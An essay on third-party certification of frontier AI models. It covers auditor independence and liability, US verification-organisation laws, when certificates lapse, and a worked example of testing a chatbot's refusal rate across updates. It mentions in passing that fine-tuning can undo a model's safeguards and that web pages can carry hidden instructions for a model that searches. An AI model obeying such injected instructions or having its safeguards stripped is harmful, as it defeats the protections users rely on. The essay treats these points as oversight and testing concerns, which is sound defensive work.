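Most certifiers are paid by the companies they assess. Banning fees that depend on the result is necessary but not enough, because the certifier may still hope for next year's contract. In other industries, auditors are often expected to get no more than 10% or 15% of their revenue from one client. That limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few leading developers. A firm whose only work was auditing eight of them for equal fees would get 12.5% of its revenue from each.

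Brundage and colleagues therefore want other ways of paying auditors, and think an AAL-3 auditor shouldn't get its money from the developer at all. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire certifiers, so that a developer couldn't threaten to take its business elsewhere.

Auditors can depend on developers for more than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. Access seems the more serious problem. Many people who understand these models well have worked with someone at a leading developer, so a strict ban on social ties could leave few competent auditors, but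 a law or a long contract could stop a developer from ending an audit it dislikes.

Somebody also has to supervise the certifiers. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the body that the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee company auditors. It would set standards subject to government approval, examine the quality of audits and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. An accreditation body is not enough on its own, since the UK had one when the Board of Agrément certified Reynobond. The new body would need enough staff to repeat some audits as well as read the reports.

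If a certificate is false, the people who relied on it may want compensation. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state assumes liability, but that doesn't settle when a certifier is at fault. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in a 2017 case about PIP, a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. The Court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. It left the conditions for compensation to national law.

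An AI certifier that wants to avoid such disputes should list which facts it checked and which it took from the developer. The developer could then sign the second list and be liable for it, much as a maker of building materials is liable for its product declaration. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith from some legal claims, but only if the auditors follow established best practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

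### Verification organisations in the United States

American lawmakers have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organisation. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains that under the original plan, which the advocacy group Fathom promoted, a developer would volunteer for certification in a risk area such as children's safety and get protection from some liability in return. This makes the certifier's own liability more important. If the certificate prevents an injured user from suing the developer, and the user can't sue the certifier either, neither has to compensate the user.

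California's first attempt at such a law, SB 813, stalled in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a revised version on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for verification organisations and AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The state must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

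The laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer has a procedure for describing its training data without checking whether the description is true.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Fathom reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* ordered a study of whether the state should license verification organisations, and the study is due on 1 November 2026.

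Two proposals in Congress would bring in such organisations nationally. According to Fathom, the FRONTIER Act would license several competing ones and hold both them and developers to a single standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the other proposal, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June. A federal law might override state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked Anthropic draft of a bill, based on the FRONTIER Act, that would have overridden much of those laws.

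Competition could lead verifiers to develop better tests, as Fathom hopes, or to attract clients by being lenient. A developer that fails with one verifier shouldn't be able to go to another without disclosing the failure. EU construction law already requires notified bodies to warn each other when they withdraw a certificate.

### When should a certificate lapse?

Brundage and colleagues recommend that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lose its status until someone reviewed the change. They admit that there is no agreement yet on how large a change in a model's abilities must be to count as material.

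When a certificate should lapse depends on the claim it covers. New instructions or tools can change what a model refuses, but not whether its developer used only licensed books. Some certificates should lapse even if the product hasn't changed, for example if a supplier's licence turns out to be invalid, if someone publishes a new way around the model's safeguards, or if the test questions leak and can't be used for the next assessment. A certificate should also lapse when the developer stops answering the certifier's questions. The British Board of Agrément renewed Arconic's certificate despite the company's silence, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses a request without justification.

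The AI Act has different rules for systems and models. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that its maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. The FDA's change plans work in much the same way.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties, including documentation, only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and then only for its own changes. For the largest Olmo 3 model, a third of the computation corresponds to training on roughly 1.9 trillion tokens. Several hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo a model's safeguards, and 300 steps of the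 size O'Brien and colleagues used come to about 9 million tokens, or about 1/200,000 of the EU's threshold.

That may be a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but it would be a bad rule for deciding when a certificate about behaviour lapses. The AI Office can restrict access to a model that breaks the rules (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*), but it has no certificate to withdraw.

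### One model, three updates

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot and also publishes the model's weights. A certifier has confirmed three claims: the developer used no unlicensed books, it filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, and the chatbot fails to refuse dangerous requests from a defined set at most 1% of the time. In the last test, the chatbot failed on 12 of 3,000 independent requests, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.65%, at 95% confidence.

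**The developer adds web search and rewrites the chatbot's instructions.** The weights and their hash stay the same, so the claims about books and filtering remain valid, but the refusal claim lapses. The certifier has to repeat the refusal test with search switched on, using new requests, and add cases in which a web page contains hidden instructions. Suppose the chatbot now fails on 45 of 3,000 requests, or 1.5%. The developer adds a filter for search results, and the chatbot then fails on 15 of another 3,000 new requests, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.77%. The certifier can restore the claim, but should report both tests. It should also warn readers that the biology filter offers less protection now that the model can search the web.

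**The developer fine-tunes the model on 50,000 examples of spreadsheet work that it bought from a supplier.** The hash changes, so the certifier must check that this training started from the certified weights and used only the declared examples. If each example has 1,000 tokens, the machines that pretrained Olmo 3 could process all 50 million tokens in about half a minute at their pretraining speed. The certifier can therefore re-run the whole stage instead of sampling it, which makes an update far easier to verify than the original training. It must also check the supplier's rights to the data, find out which model wrote any synthetic examples, and search all the examples for test questions. The biology claim still holds because it covers only pretraining.

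Because narrow training can have broad effects, the certifier must repeat all the behaviour tests, including those that have nothing to do with spreadsheets.

**A bank downloads the new weights and fine-tunes them with LoRA on its own letters.** LoRA keeps its additions separate from the original weights, so the hash of those weights still matches the certificate, even though the bank's model may behave quite differently. The certificate therefore has to state that it covers the weights only when nothing is added to them. The bank can still rely on the claims about the original training data, but it has to account for its own letters and test the finished tool on the requests its customers send. Its fine-tuning uses far less than one-third of the original training compute, the EU's threshold, so it wouldn't have to document a new general-purpose model. But if the bank uses the tool to decide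 who gets a loan, it will be the provider of a high-risk system and have to assess that system itself.

Between updates, the certifier can watch for unreported changes. It could send the chatbot 100 of its test requests a day through ordinary customer accounts and raise an alarm if three or more fail. With a true failure rate of 0.4%, this would cause a false alarm about once every four months. If an unannounced change raised the rate to 5%, the certifier would have an 88% chance of noticing on the first day.
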